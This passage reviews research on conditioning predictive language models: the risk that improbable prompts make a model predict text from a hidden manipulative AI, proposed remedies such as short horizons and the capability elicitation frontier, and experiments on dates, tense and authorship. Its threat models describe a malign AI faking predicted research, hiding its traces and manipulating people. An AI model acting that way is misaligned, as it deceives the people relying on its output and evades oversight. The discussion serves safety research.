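With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and an alternative that works half the time, *x* must exceed 0.001. If the alternative works nine times in ten, *x* must exceed 0.009, because the prompter is giving up a better alternative. Lucassen and Hubinger warn against going near this limit, since a prompter there would need extraordinary confidence in the forecasts it is based on. The rule also assumes that every prediction without a manipulative AI leads to success.

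The same post explains why anybody would take the risk. Let *n* be the model's prior probability that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI, and *c* the chance that a plan works if people really try it. Somebody who conditions on the plan having worked gets a genuine result with probability

n × c / (n × c + 1 − n).

For *n* = 0.999 and a plan with a 10 percent chance of success, the formula gives 99 percent. Conditioning discards the worlds in which the plan failed, so the prompter reads only about the successes. By this formula, predicting beats acting whenever *c*, the plan's chance of success, is below 2 − 1/*n*. That covers almost any plan at *n* = 0.999, only plans with less than a one-in-three chance at *n* = 0.6, and no plans at *n* = 0.5 or below.

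These figures make the proposal look better than it is, because the formula assumes that our world contains no manipulative AI and that a written result is enough. Lucassen and Hubinger do point out that only text can come back from a predicted world, so a political victory in that world would not help ours. But a plan that solves alignment on paper while destroying any chance of using the solution would work perfectly well as a condition, even though it would be terrible in reality.

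Suppose time is the main constraint, with alignment expected to take 35 years and dangerous AI expected in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two are independent, researchers finish first only about 8 percent of the time. Predictions that saved ten years of work would raise that to 50 percent, so they would be worth having even with a large risk of manipulation. Someone who expects alignment to be finished well before dangerous AI arrives should accept much less risk.

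### What the limit assumes

The simple result assumes an AI that can anticipate whatever condition people will use and that aims to produce it, as Lucassen and Hubinger openly state. If the AI would instead produce the condition with some probability *q*, the floor falls from *s* to *s* × *q*, an adjustment Hubinger and colleagues also make. With *s* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the limit on the shift rises to 16.6 bits. For a condition with an ordinary probability of 0.001, the AI explanation now has a probability of about 1 percent, down from 50 percent. For a one-in-a-million condition, the AI is still the more likely explanation, at 91 percent.

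If *q* is smaller than *p*, the condition is evidence against the AI. A reader of Lucassen and Hubinger's post made this point and suggested choosing at random among many equally useful conditions, so that no AI could guess which one to fake. The reply was that this appears to gain nothing over the weaker condition that at least one of them happens.

Ordinary detail does little harm for the same reason, since an AI couldn't foresee it any better than chance. The risk comes from features an AI would have a special reason to supply, and a solution to alignment is an obvious example.

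The other large assumption is that the model reasons ideally. A model that has never learned to consider hidden AIs effectively has *s* = 0, so the floor doesn't apply to it, although it may fail in other ways. Jermyn worried about a model that relies too heavily on its training data. If a prompter conditions on events that should have prevented the industrial revolution, such a model might still predict aeroplanes because they appeared throughout that data. One reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that a capable model would simulate a world at all. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A model that goes straight to the answer might never infer how a condition came about. The prompter would then avoid the floor but also lose the inference about history that was supposed to make the answer good.

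Even for an ideal reasoner, what matters is the probability the model itself assigns to a condition. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that represents international politics more accurately than its users do and assigns a very low probability to a major nuclear war. Its users might choose a nuclear war as a condition, thinking it only moderately improbable, when the model's probability for it is far below the floor. When the model is predicting the future, people could ask it for the probabilities first, but this would be much harder for altered versions of the present.

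The text could also come from a person typing a prompt rather than from an AI. A person can type nearly any text, so the same algebra applies, with a much larger *s*. The possibility that the data comes from a simulation adds a separate floor, which Hubinger and colleagues think is harder to deal with because choosing a different scenario can't lower it.

### Choosing a scenario that stays above the floor

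Hubinger and colleagues discuss a series of remedies, some taken from the 2022 posts. Nearly every remedy reduces one danger by giving up something else.

The simplest approach is to predict only a short way ahead, which leaves little time for anyone to build a dangerous AI. Jermyn suggested asking for the Alignment Forum as it will look in five years, with no other condition. This adds no improbability, and anyone who thinks five years is too long can choose a shorter period. A prompter could then add mild conditions, such as researchers having spent more time on the questions that seem most important, or could ask what people five years from now wish they had worked on instead. However, only a little research gets done in a short period, and asking for a large result in that time makes the condition improbable again.

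The period could be longer if AI progress were slower in the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues list possible causes, including broken supply chains, higher computing prices, a solar flare, a loss of interest in AI, and disasters that destroy chip factories. They even consider a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. The model only has to assign these events a reasonably high probability, and Hubinger and colleagues don't want any of them to happen. Jermyn suggested a milder condition, a US ban on exporting chip designs, which might delay AI by a few years while manufacturers built new factories.

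Such a condition reduces the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI later, but does nothing about one that already exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous AI existing today is 0.1 percent, the chance of one appearing in the next ten years is 20 percent, and a disaster might cut that 20 percent to 1 percent. If the disaster has a probability of 2 percent, the chance that an existing AI is faking the reports of it rises to about 5 percent, and the total risk is about 6 percent, clearly better than 20. But if the disaster has a probability of only 0.1 percent, the total risk is about 50 percent, which is worse than the 20 percent risk without the condition.

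Jermyn argues that the order of the conditions also matters. A prompter might want centuries of research from a civilisation that has turned away from AI, perhaps because a new religion holds that only human work has dignity. Several large, coordinated changes in human values look like manipulation unless something has already made AI very unlikely in that period. Jermyn would therefore first gain a few years by modest means, then explore such histories gradually. A reader doubted that a model able to predict 1,000 years of history would arrive before dangerous AI did. Jermyn wasn't confident either way, but noted that predicting a longer history may need less computation per year, since a good model can take shortcuts.

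#### Moving the starting point into the past

The floor is the probability that a dangerous AI already exists, so it was lower in earlier years. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor strong enough for this plan, and that uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could be enough to raise it that far. Developers could keep the floor lower by training a model only on older data and having it predict no further than the present, but they would give up a lot of recent data and many useful conditions.

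Developers could also train a model on all available data and then condition it on a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But a model trained on data up to 2022 has evidence that no such war happened. It might treat the altered history as real, or it might infer that the prompt is fiction or a manipulated record. Even a model with no recent data has evidence that it exists, and might therefore predict only histories that lead to its creation.

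#### Running predictions side by side

A prompter who needs more than five years of research could ask for the first five years, condition on those results existing today, and then ask for the next five. Jermyn rejected this because the sudden appearance of five years of research almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved. Each repetition makes the starting point stranger. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model would eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They don't find this reassuring, since the model may not think the most likely such predictor is safe.

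Separate predictions that never feed into each other avoid this accumulation. If a plan has two independent steps, each with a 10 percent chance, and *n* is 0.99, then by Lucassen and Hubinger's formulas, conditioning on both steps at once gives a genuine result about 50 percent of the time. Conditioning on each step in its own run gives two genuine results about 82 percent of the time. When the steps have chances of 90 and 10 percent, there is almost no difference between the two methods.

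This helps only if the problem divides into parts that people can work on separately. Jermyn called such problems broad, as opposed to deep problems, where each result depends on the one before. Nobody knows whether alignment is broad or deep. If it is deep, parallel runs are a poor substitute for a long period of continuous work.

The risk also accumulates over many runs. If each independent run has a 1 percent chance of predicting a deceptive AI, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 runs will do so. Hubinger and colleagues hope the risks are correlated. The model may already be nearly certain whether such AIs exist, and the uncertainty may be mostly ours. In that case the runs are either all safe or all unsafe, and doing more runs adds no danger. Lucassen and Hubinger had raised this possibility in 2022, but they warned that an AI that understood the situation could hide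 its traces on the internet. The model would then remain uncertain, and the outcomes would vary from run to run.

#### Allowing AIs, or filtering them out

Another approach is to accept that the predicted author may be an AI and try to make it a safe one. The prompter could condition on all the major laboratories using a method that seems safer, or on more coordination and testing than there has been in reality. Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a backup, because the prompter would have to know which method to name, and someone who knew that could simply build the safe system. If the model is certain that the method doesn't work, a report of its success will only raise the probability it assigns to mistakes or manipulation.

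Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns to predict only text that no AI wrote. A single AI-written page left in the data would contradict that rule, and the model might learn a different rule for what was filtered out. A malign AI could also get people to write what it wants, an objection that Hubinger and colleagues consider possibly fatal.

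They are somewhat more positive about asking the model how to condition models. Human progress on that question would be less surprising than humans solving alignment, so a human author remains more plausible. However, the predicted researchers might conclude that there is no way to condition models safely, and the developers would have used up their lead over less careful competitors to learn this.

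### The capability elicitation frontier

The last remedy in the 2023 paper is to request less capable work. If people could plausibly have written the text, the model has less reason to predict that an AI wrote it. On the strictest version of this view, conditioning is safe only for work below human level, and the other remedies are attempts to raise that limit. Hubinger and colleagues hope to raise it from what a typical person could do to what they call "max human", the best that any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Requesting anything beyond that makes it almost certain that the model will predict an AI author.

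The *capability elicitation frontier* is the line along which a prompter asks for exactly as much as the model can do. Asking for less leaves some of the model's ability unused, while asking for more makes the condition less probable and an AI author more likely, without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues accept that asking for too much will often bring out the best a model can do, but because of the added risk, they advise against asking for "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" until a model can produce one.

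Hubinger and colleagues suggest finding this line by listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring output quality for each, and stopping when quality levels off. That should work for tasks with clear scores, but it is less reliable for alignment research, where people have trouble telling a good answer from a persuasive one. Text that a model predicts from a manipulative AI might well look like a further improvement, and the prompter would continue down the list when they should stop.

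As models improve, they pass through three stages. Weak models have no dangerous abilities, so any way of using them is safe. For stronger models, careful conditioning may work until their abilities exceed the human maximum. Conditioning can't safely bring out abilities beyond that level, and Hubinger and colleagues know of no other method that can. They therefore don't offer the approach as a permanent solution. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will fall in the middle stage, and that people can use those models to align the next ones.

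Asking a model to reason step by step gives it more computation, but it also conditions it on the text coming from a good reasoner. As AIs become better reasoners than people, that reasoner is increasingly likely to be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore combine such prompts with conditions that point to a human author.

### A future world or an altered present

A prompter can set the same achievement in 2050 or in the present. Each date makes an unintended cause more likely in a different way, and Hubinger and colleagues do not settle on either date.

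A later date raises *p*, because people will have had decades to work, but it also raises the chance that a dangerous AI exists. Placing the achievement in the present lowers both. A predictor limited to the present also can't show abilities that nobody today could plausibly have, because however capable the model is, it will predict that any attempt to use them fails.

A prompter may not be able to choose whether a model reads a condition as being about the present or the future. A model trained only on past text may treat every condition as a claim about the present, however unlikely that makes the condition. Hubinger and colleagues think training could change this if developers fed in the data in chronological order, so that the model always predicted text from later than anything it had seen. But with continuous data the time gaps would be tiny, and using larger gaps would leave few examples.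 Practice at predicting the next minute may not carry over to predicting the next decade.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why the altered present may be less dangerous than it looks. Given unusually good alignment research today, a model could infer that alignment research as a whole is further along, rather than that something extremely unlikely happened or that a hidden AI exists. This milder difference would limit how improbable the scenario gets, and so how weird the predictions become.

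In the formula, *p* is the sum over all the ordinary routes to a condition, so a prompter who considers only the most direct one will underestimate it. Suppose a solution has a one-in-a-million chance in the field as it stands. Suppose also that the model assigns a 1 percent probability to the field being much more advanced than its training data suggests, and that a field that advanced would have a 10 percent chance of producing the solution. Including this second route raises *p* from one in a million to about 0.001. With *s* = 0.001, the probability of a hidden AI then drops from 99.9 percent to 50 percent.

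A real model would probably assign less than 1 percent probability to the more advanced field. Researchers publish most of what they do, and a model trained on all of it may be nearly certain about the state of the field. Developers could remove the contradicting documents from the training data, which would build the condition into the model's prior instead of its prompt. Hubinger and colleagues mention this option but note that the model might then learn to predict the filtering. Lucassen and Hubinger discuss the reverse, removing documents that make a manipulative AI seem likely, and expect it to make the model less capable.

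### Later criticism and defence

*The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024), by another co-author of the 2023 paper, reported that reactions to that paper had been mostly positive, but that there was little discussion and few people took up its ideas. Hudson attributed this partly to the 2023 paper's size, since it tried to establish a research area and solve a problem within it at the same time.

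A critic in the comments on *The Case for Predictive Models* argued that using only safe conditions to reduce danger could leave developers depending on a more dangerous model. The critic's example used GPT-6 and GPT-8, two models that did not yet exist. Suppose GPT-6 could make safety research ten times faster when used to its full ability. Developers who used only safe conditions would get less out of it, and might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same speedup. But GPT-8 would be much smarter and therefore much riskier, and everybody would have to agree to wait for it.

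The strength of this objection depends on how much careful conditioning gives up. Hubinger and colleagues had expected it to give up little as long as the model's abilities stayed below the human maximum. The critic assumed a gap of two model generations, and neither side measured the gap. Hudson agreed that larger models are much riskier but expected developers to build them anyway. That makes work on conditioning a worthwhile precaution, even if nobody would choose to wait for those models.

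## Early demonstrations with unlikely titles and future dates

The earliest evidence about improbable prompts comes from people who typed them into models and read the output. Between 2020 and early 2023, they mostly used OpenAI models. The base model was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. OpenAI post-trained later versions to follow instructions, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from the GPT-3.5 series.

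To produce text, software repeatedly picks the next token using the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe models like GPT-3 as "multiverse generators", because one prompt can lead to many different texts and each run produces only one of them. A single sample shows that a certain reading of a prompt occurs, but not how often it occurs, whether other models share it, or what in the prompt caused it.

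Setting the temperature to zero hides this problem without solving it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post about experiments by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes a post-trained version of GPT-3 that almost always answered 63 when asked for a random number. The model gave 63 a probability of about 36 percent. At temperature zero it would answer 63 every time, and nobody would see the 64 percent it gave to other answers. Rewording the request made the model settle on a different number.

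### Titles about solving alignment

Hubinger and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003 at temperature zero with the document title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem". It described alignment as complex and multifaceted, and recommended defining the system's goals and then developing an ethical framework for its behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' interpretation, the model predicted that a paper with this title would not contain a solution. They add that this prediction seems correct for any such paper written at the time.

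They then changed the title to "ARC Technical Report: A full solution to the AI alignment problem". ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault. This time the text read, "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem". It listed the report's contents as the current state of the problem, then a comprehensive approach with a set of principles and strategies, and finally the implications.

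Hubinger and colleagues read this as an apparent attempt at a solution, which they attribute to conditioning the model on a situation in which human research would be better. They note that the model may be predicting an ARC report that solves alignment, or only one that claims to, and they say they can't tell whether the text is the best the model can produce. The passage they print is an introduction that lists the report's planned contents but includes none of them.

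The words "Technical Report" could also explain the difference. The new title added them along with the name of a research group, and introductions to technical reports usually announce what the report presents. A model with no information about ARC could have written the second text. Such information might not have helped much anyway, since the group's report on the vault sets out an open problem. Trying the same title with "Technical Report" alone, or with the name of an organisation that has nothing to do with AI, would help to separate these explanations. As the random-number example suggests, another check would be to reword each title slightly and see whether the difference remains.

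Post-training also makes the result harder to interpret. "Unfortunately, there is no single solution" is an odd first sentence for a paper but a natural reply from an assistant, so the model may have treated the bare title as a user's question. Post-training alone can't explain why the two texts differ, since the same model wrote both, but it could explain why the model didn't claim a solution when given the plain title.

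Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of these prompts on davinci, the base model. At temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised passages, so they had trouble getting sensible text. They still had the impression that davinci was not predicting a real solution after the plain title. They print no davinci output, so their printed evidence for the contrast between the two titles comes from a post-trained model.

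An older version of GPT-3, with less post-training, gave janus a similar result when prompted with "Here is the answer to the question of whether God exists". According to Astral Codex Ten, the model continued in the style of an average Facebook comment on theology. Nobody is in a position to give the promised answer, and most people who write such a sentence online are probably writing comments of that sort, so this is roughly what a text predictor should produce.

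A task with right answers provides better evidence that the apparent source affects quality. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's writing, reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's sort function, where the next line is nearly always a correctly sorted list. By this account, janus's prompts for such tasks got better results than OpenAI had reported when it released the model. The result shows that a prompter can improve a model's work by choosing a plausible source, but because a Python tutorial is a very ordinary document, it leaves open what happens when the source is implausible.

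### Articles dated in the future

The ARC example replaced an earlier one, in which Hubinger and colleagues added a future date to the title about solving alignment. They removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect of the date "wasn't clearly real". They say that each sample they print was their first attempt to get the behaviour they wanted, with no selection among outputs. That is good practice, but it offers little protection. The abandoned example shows that a first attempt can look convincing and still not hold up in further tests.

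In further tests, they found that even when they explicitly told GPT-3.5 to write from a future date, it tended to write as someone living in the present and to use "today" for the actual date, not the future one. They took this as a sign that the model was describing an article written now that claims to come from the future.

The slip with "today" doesn't fit that explanation very well. A person in 2023 who invents an article from 2050 will normally use "today" to mean 2050, to keep up the pretence, and a model that predicted this person accurately would do the same. Using "today" for the real present seems more likely to come from a model that failed to carry the date through the text, or that treated the date as the topic of an ordinary essay. The slip is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was not predicting a real future, but weaker evidence that it had inferred the article was fiction.

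Hubinger and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, changing only the date of each article. The model often called an article inauthentic when its date was later than 2022, even if it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. This happened even when the article contained no obvious clues to when it was written, such as references to the events of a particular year.

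The pattern was irregular, however. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and then accept it again with the date 2100. A reader who knows that it is 2022 has no reason to find 2100 more believable than 2050, so the model may instead have learned something about particular years. For example, 2050 is common in forecasts and stories about the future, which could make a plain news report with that date look out of place. This is a guess, and testing it would require trying many articles with every year in between.

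The model also missed clues that a human reader would catch. It accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, although the United States holds midterms only in even-numbered years. It also accepted an article about snowy weather in New York dated July.

These misses matter for the proposal to steer a model with added context, because consistent details help only if the model's predictions depend on whether the details fit together. If a model misses the conflict in a prompt that describes snow in July, carefully matching the date to the other details may have no effect. Such a model would also be easier to deceive, since it would miss a prompter's mistakes.

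Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and indirect, and say they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They give no counts, so "often" could mean most articles or a large minority. "Inauthentic" covers a short story, a forgery and a real article with a misprinted date, and a predictor should continue each differently.

The test also relies on the model's answers to questions about a text. These answers may not match what the model's next-word probabilities imply, as with GPT-4o in Dalal and colleagues' experiment. Text-davinci-002 might have called an article inauthentic and still continued it as ordinary news.

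People who wrote fiction with GPT-3 used future dates more freely. janus's *Prophecies* is a series of quotations, with dates running from the past into the future, that can be read as anticipating GPT. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains that janus fed real texts to base models and selected the future-dated quotations from what the models generated. These quotations describe an approaching singularity, a period of runaway technological change. In one late chapter, the narrator says of a set of writings that "these words seem to flow from an inhuman mind at war with itself".

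A base model can therefore continue a document past the present without a break to point out that the dates are in the future. But the earlier entries in this document had already established the sequence of dates and the subject of artificial minds, so the date alone can't explain the passage. The published work is also an unreliable record of the model's input, because some of the quotations dated in the past were generated too, and somebody has since added real quotations as the predicted years went by.

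### Text attributed to an AI

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the danger of a model inferring that an AI wrote the text it is continuing. They gave text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI" at temperature zero, and it wrote a short, bland article about automation, unemployment and the misuse of AI. When they then added "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer".

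They inferred that, by the end of the article, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. Sampling at temperature zero doesn't justify that inference, because it picks the single most probable answer, and the probability of a human author is divided among many names. Suppose a model gives 99 percent to human authors, divided evenly among 1,000 names, and 1 percent to "an AI writer". Each name then has a probability of about 0.1 percent, so "an AI writer" is the most probable single answer, even though a human author is 99 times as probable as an AI one. Adding up the probabilities of all the human answers and all the AI answers would have shown which kind of author the model gave more probability.

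When Hubinger and colleagues instead put the sentence about authorship directly under the title, the model named the author as "Sophia". They suggest two explanations for the change. The model may have inferred from the blandness of the finished article that an AI wrote it, or a sentence about authorship at the end of an article may be typical of AI-written pages. Only the first explanation would mean that the model recognised its own kind of writing. The comparison is also imperfect because Sophia is the name of a well-known humanoid robot, and an article about AI could easily prompt that name.

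They mention two further difficulties. OpenAI's post-training may have made text-davinci-002 more likely to mention AI as the author. Also, the samples came out the same when repeated on the same day, but later attempts gave different text, even at temperature zero. They suspect that something about the model had changed, in which case anyone investigating the example further would have been studying a different system.

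Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which nobody asked GPT-3 about the author. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating itself. In one text about Loom, a program janus built for writing with language models, it repeated the word "and" on line after line, then broke out of the loop with the sentence "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model".

According to the post, GPT-3's training data included discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model, and many of the endlessly repeating passages in that data were samples quoted in those discussions. The repetition was therefore evidence about the kind of document, and the model could reasonably draw its conclusion without any self-knowledge. However, the text had already introduced the subject of language models before the loop began, by mentioning an AI and a program for exploring its outputs, so a loop in an unrelated text,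 such as a recipe, would have been a better test.

According to janus, a similar process happens in stories. GPT-3 makes a mistake, such as giving a character in a Victorian novel a mobile phone, and the mistake becomes part of the text it must continue. Human authors seldom put phones in Victorian novels by accident, so the model continues the text as a kind of story that would include one deliberately, such as a dream or a simulation, and the characters start to discuss whether their world is real. On this account, an ordinary prompt can become improbable as the model's own errors accumulate in it.

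One elaborate example is a chapter that janus generated in the style of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan novel. In it, a professor explains a branch of magic that clearly resembles a language model and produces books containing infinitely many possible stories. A slide begins to type itself and describes a "nonsense machine". Harry then guesses that reading the page creates a universe out of whatever he is thinking.

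Astral Codex Ten calls this example a "rigged demo". Loom shows several continuations at each point and lets the user choose which to extend, and janus did this for a long time before picking a favourite result. The blog post then quotes the best parts. Someone who chooses among four continuations at each of 20 points selects one of about a trillion possible paths. Each choice also becomes part of the next prompt, so a curator who likes hints of self-awareness keeps giving the model more evidence that it is continuing a story about self-awareness. The chapter shows that GPT-3 could write such a story with a person steering it, but doesn't show how often it would do so alone.

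## Controlled tests with dates after the training cutoff

When Hubinger and colleagues changed the dates on newspaper articles, other details in each article could also have influenced the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues used prompts that contain almost nothing except a date. They gave a model prompts such as "In 1960 there" and measured how probable each verb was as the next word. For 1960 the model should favour "was" or "were", and for 2040 it should favour "will". The year at which it switches suggests where the model places the boundary between past and future.

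### The year at which verbs change tense

The *tense-implied year* is the first year in a chosen range for which "is", "are" and "will" have a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". The measure groups present and future forms because the present tense can also describe a scheduled event, as in "In 2025 there is an election". Over the years 1950 to 2050, these five words received more than 90 percent of the probability on average in every model tested, so the measure leaves out little of it.

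Across 13 base models, the tense-implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. When the prompt included a month ("In 2023 May there"), the average error was 9 months. More than half of that came from one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which didn't switch tense until January 2029. The other 12 were off by less than five months on average.

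The change of tense also appeared with other wordings, including "In the magic show in 2019, there magically". Van Adrichem and colleagues then reversed the order, putting the tense before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". The probabilities of both sentences rose towards the cutoff and fell sharply there. The researchers count this as support for the main result, but a fall in both tenses mostly shows that the model assigns a lower probability to any mention of later years.

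Two other tests gave no clear boundary. In one, the prompts named an event instead of a year. For example, "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" refers to 2026. The OLMo 2 models, whose data ends in December 2023, favoured the past tense even for future events. Some of the events were unknown in 2023, but the Olympic host cities had won their bids years earlier. The models may have favoured the past tense because people mostly write "During the such-and-such, there" when they look back on something.

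The other test used prompts about the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. For 4 percent of the prompts, the base models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff, and for 81 percent they gave an older answer. So a model can switch tenses in the right year without using that year to work out which facts are current.

### Word counts and the date of writing

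Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted the verbs in samples of the OLMo 2 training data. One count included only verbs that followed the exact phrase "In [year] there". A looser count included verbs anywhere in the same sentence as "in [year]". Each count gives its own tense-implied year without using a neural network.

| Source of the tense-implied year | After the first stage of base training | After the second stage |
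|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count within sentences | 2017 | 2023 |

When the training data changed, the models' year shifted, and so did the counts. Year by year, the exact-phrase count was also closer to the models' tense probabilities than a baseline that ignored the year. This advantage was smaller in the second stage, so the counts don't fully explain the tense probabilities.

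An ideal predictor would produce much the same pattern without any opinion about what year it is now. The prompt doesn't reveal when the sentence was written, so the predictor has to average over the possible dates of writing:

The probability that "In 2022 there" continues in the past tense depends on when the text was written. It is the average, over each possible year of writing t, of the probability that text written in year t would use the past tense about 2022, weighted by the probability that the text was written in year t given the prompt: P(past tense | "In 2022 there") = Σₜ P(past tense | 2022, written in year t) × P(written in year t | "In 2022 there").

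Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection ending in December 2023 contains 100 sentences that begin "In 2022 there". People wrote 25 of them before 2022, 35 during 2022 and 40 afterwards. If the earlier writers all use the future tense, the later ones all use the past tense, and those writing in 2022 divide evenly between the two, then 57.5 percent of the sentences are in the past tense. The collection also has 80 sentences about 2023, 30 written before that year and 50 during it. With the same pattern of tenses, only 31 percent of these are in the past tense, so the majority switches from past to future at 2023. A predictor trained on this collection would make the same switch because it has learned when people who mention a given year tend to be writing, not because it has concluded that it is reading a page from 2023.

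The tense test is therefore a good way to estimate where a model's training data ends, but by itself it can't show whether the model's choice of tense reflects a habit of phrasing or an inference about the world. Adding a date of writing to the prompt should distinguish the two. On a page dated 2010, a predictor that uses the date should write "In 2015 there will be", whatever the usual phrasing is.

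### The stated year

The *stated year* is the year a model outputs when prompted for it directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it in base models by averaging the most probable answers to ten openings such as "Today, the year is". The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and assigned its most probable year a probability of only about 6 percent. This uncertainty makes sense for a text predictor, since an undated page could come from almost any year the training data covers.

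That changed in the first step of post-training, which uses example conversations. The model then answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 percent. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this training with altered data. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a single year, but the year was 2021. When they instead added a constant to all the four-digit numbers, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount. So learning to follow instructions makes the model answer with one year consistently, and the years in the example conversations largely determine which one.

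The two years also seem to depend on different internal processes. In the 7B model, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in the internal activity that carries the information linking a year to its tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, copied the activity along this direction from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted tense changed to match. They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the right tense only 14 percent of the time, the share of pairs in which the tense should have stayed the same.

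They compare this to how models recall facts, with the year in place of a country and the tense in place of its capital. The direction is also less specific than "the time of an event". In five of the early layers, copying from a number in a sum, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953 is", set the tense correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but the effect disappeared in later layers. In the early layers, the model therefore seems to sort any number that looks like a year, which it could do without estimating when the text was written.

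For the stated year, they switched off small groups of layers at one token at a time and recorded how much the answer changed. The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the other places that mattered varied with the wording. They found no route that all the wordings shared. There could still be a shared route that this method misses, but the result clearly differs from that of the tense test.

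### Attempts to move the year

If a model treats a date as information about when a text was written, naming a different year should change the tense-implied year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by giving a 1B OLMo 2 model a *system prompt* (text that a developer places before a conversation) that read "The current year is" followed by one of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model had seen a system prompt of this kind, naming 2023, during post-training.

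The stated year matched the year in the system prompt in 94.6 percent of cases, and the year implied by verb tense matched in 1.7 percent (6 of 351). In a later comparison across models, the figures for the same model were 94.0 and 2.0 percent. Whatever year the system prompt named, the verbs always switched tense between 2019 and 2030, so most of the 351 years could not match. A version of the model that had not trained with such system prompts gave the right stated year about half the time, and the year its verbs implied was just as hard to change.

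Larger and newer models gave more varied results:

| Post-trained model | Stated year matches | Tense-implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

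Neither column rises steadily with model size. The best result for tense, 53.3 percent, came from one of the two largest models, but the 27B Gemma model did worse than the 4B one. In two models, the system prompt moved the tense-implied year more often than the stated year, so the tense-implied year isn't always harder to change. The percentages count only exact matches, so a model whose verbs always switched one year late would score zero despite using the date almost perfectly.

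These results don't show that the models treated the system prompt as fiction. A novelist who sets a story in 2050 writes that there *was* a flood in 2040, and a reporter in the real 2050 would do the same. A model should therefore shift to the past tense whether it treats the prompt as fiction or as fact. The small OLMo 2 model hardly shifted at all, which suggests that it mostly ignored the date when choosing a tense. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake when it used "today" for the real present in text supposedly written in the future.

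The implications for base models are less clear, because every model in the prompting experiments had gone through post-training. A date in a system prompt is also different from a date on a document. An assistant may have learned to look up the year in its system prompt when a user asks for it, without learning that the year should affect the rest of its writing.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change the models themselves. They tested the models with shifted years in their post-training data and edited the network's weights directly. They used one editing method, which changes a single fact, on "The current year is". It changed the stated year to each of the eight target years but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. They used another method, which changes many associations at once, on the links between years and tenses. The table below gives the tense-implied year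 after three of these attempts on the 1B model.

| Target year | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Editing the year–tense links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Year-shifted fine-tuning seems to have worked fairly well for 2041 and 2058, but the models' overall pattern of verb tenses was poor. Van Adrichem and colleagues scored it against a perfect pattern, which has the past tense in every year before the target and the present or future from then on. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave the two tenses equal probability in every year would score 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2. The models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse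 than equal odds on either scale. The tense-implied year records only the first switch away from the past tense, so these models may have gone back to it for many later years.

Editing the links between years and tenses came within six years of every target and gave nearly perfect patterns, with scores of 0.10 or less. The training sentences for the edit differed from the test prompt, so the model had learned more than one phrase. But it still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023, even if it wrote about 2100 in the past tense. None of the methods gave these models a single current year that controlled both the tense they used and the year they stated.

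### Why the cutoff is blurred

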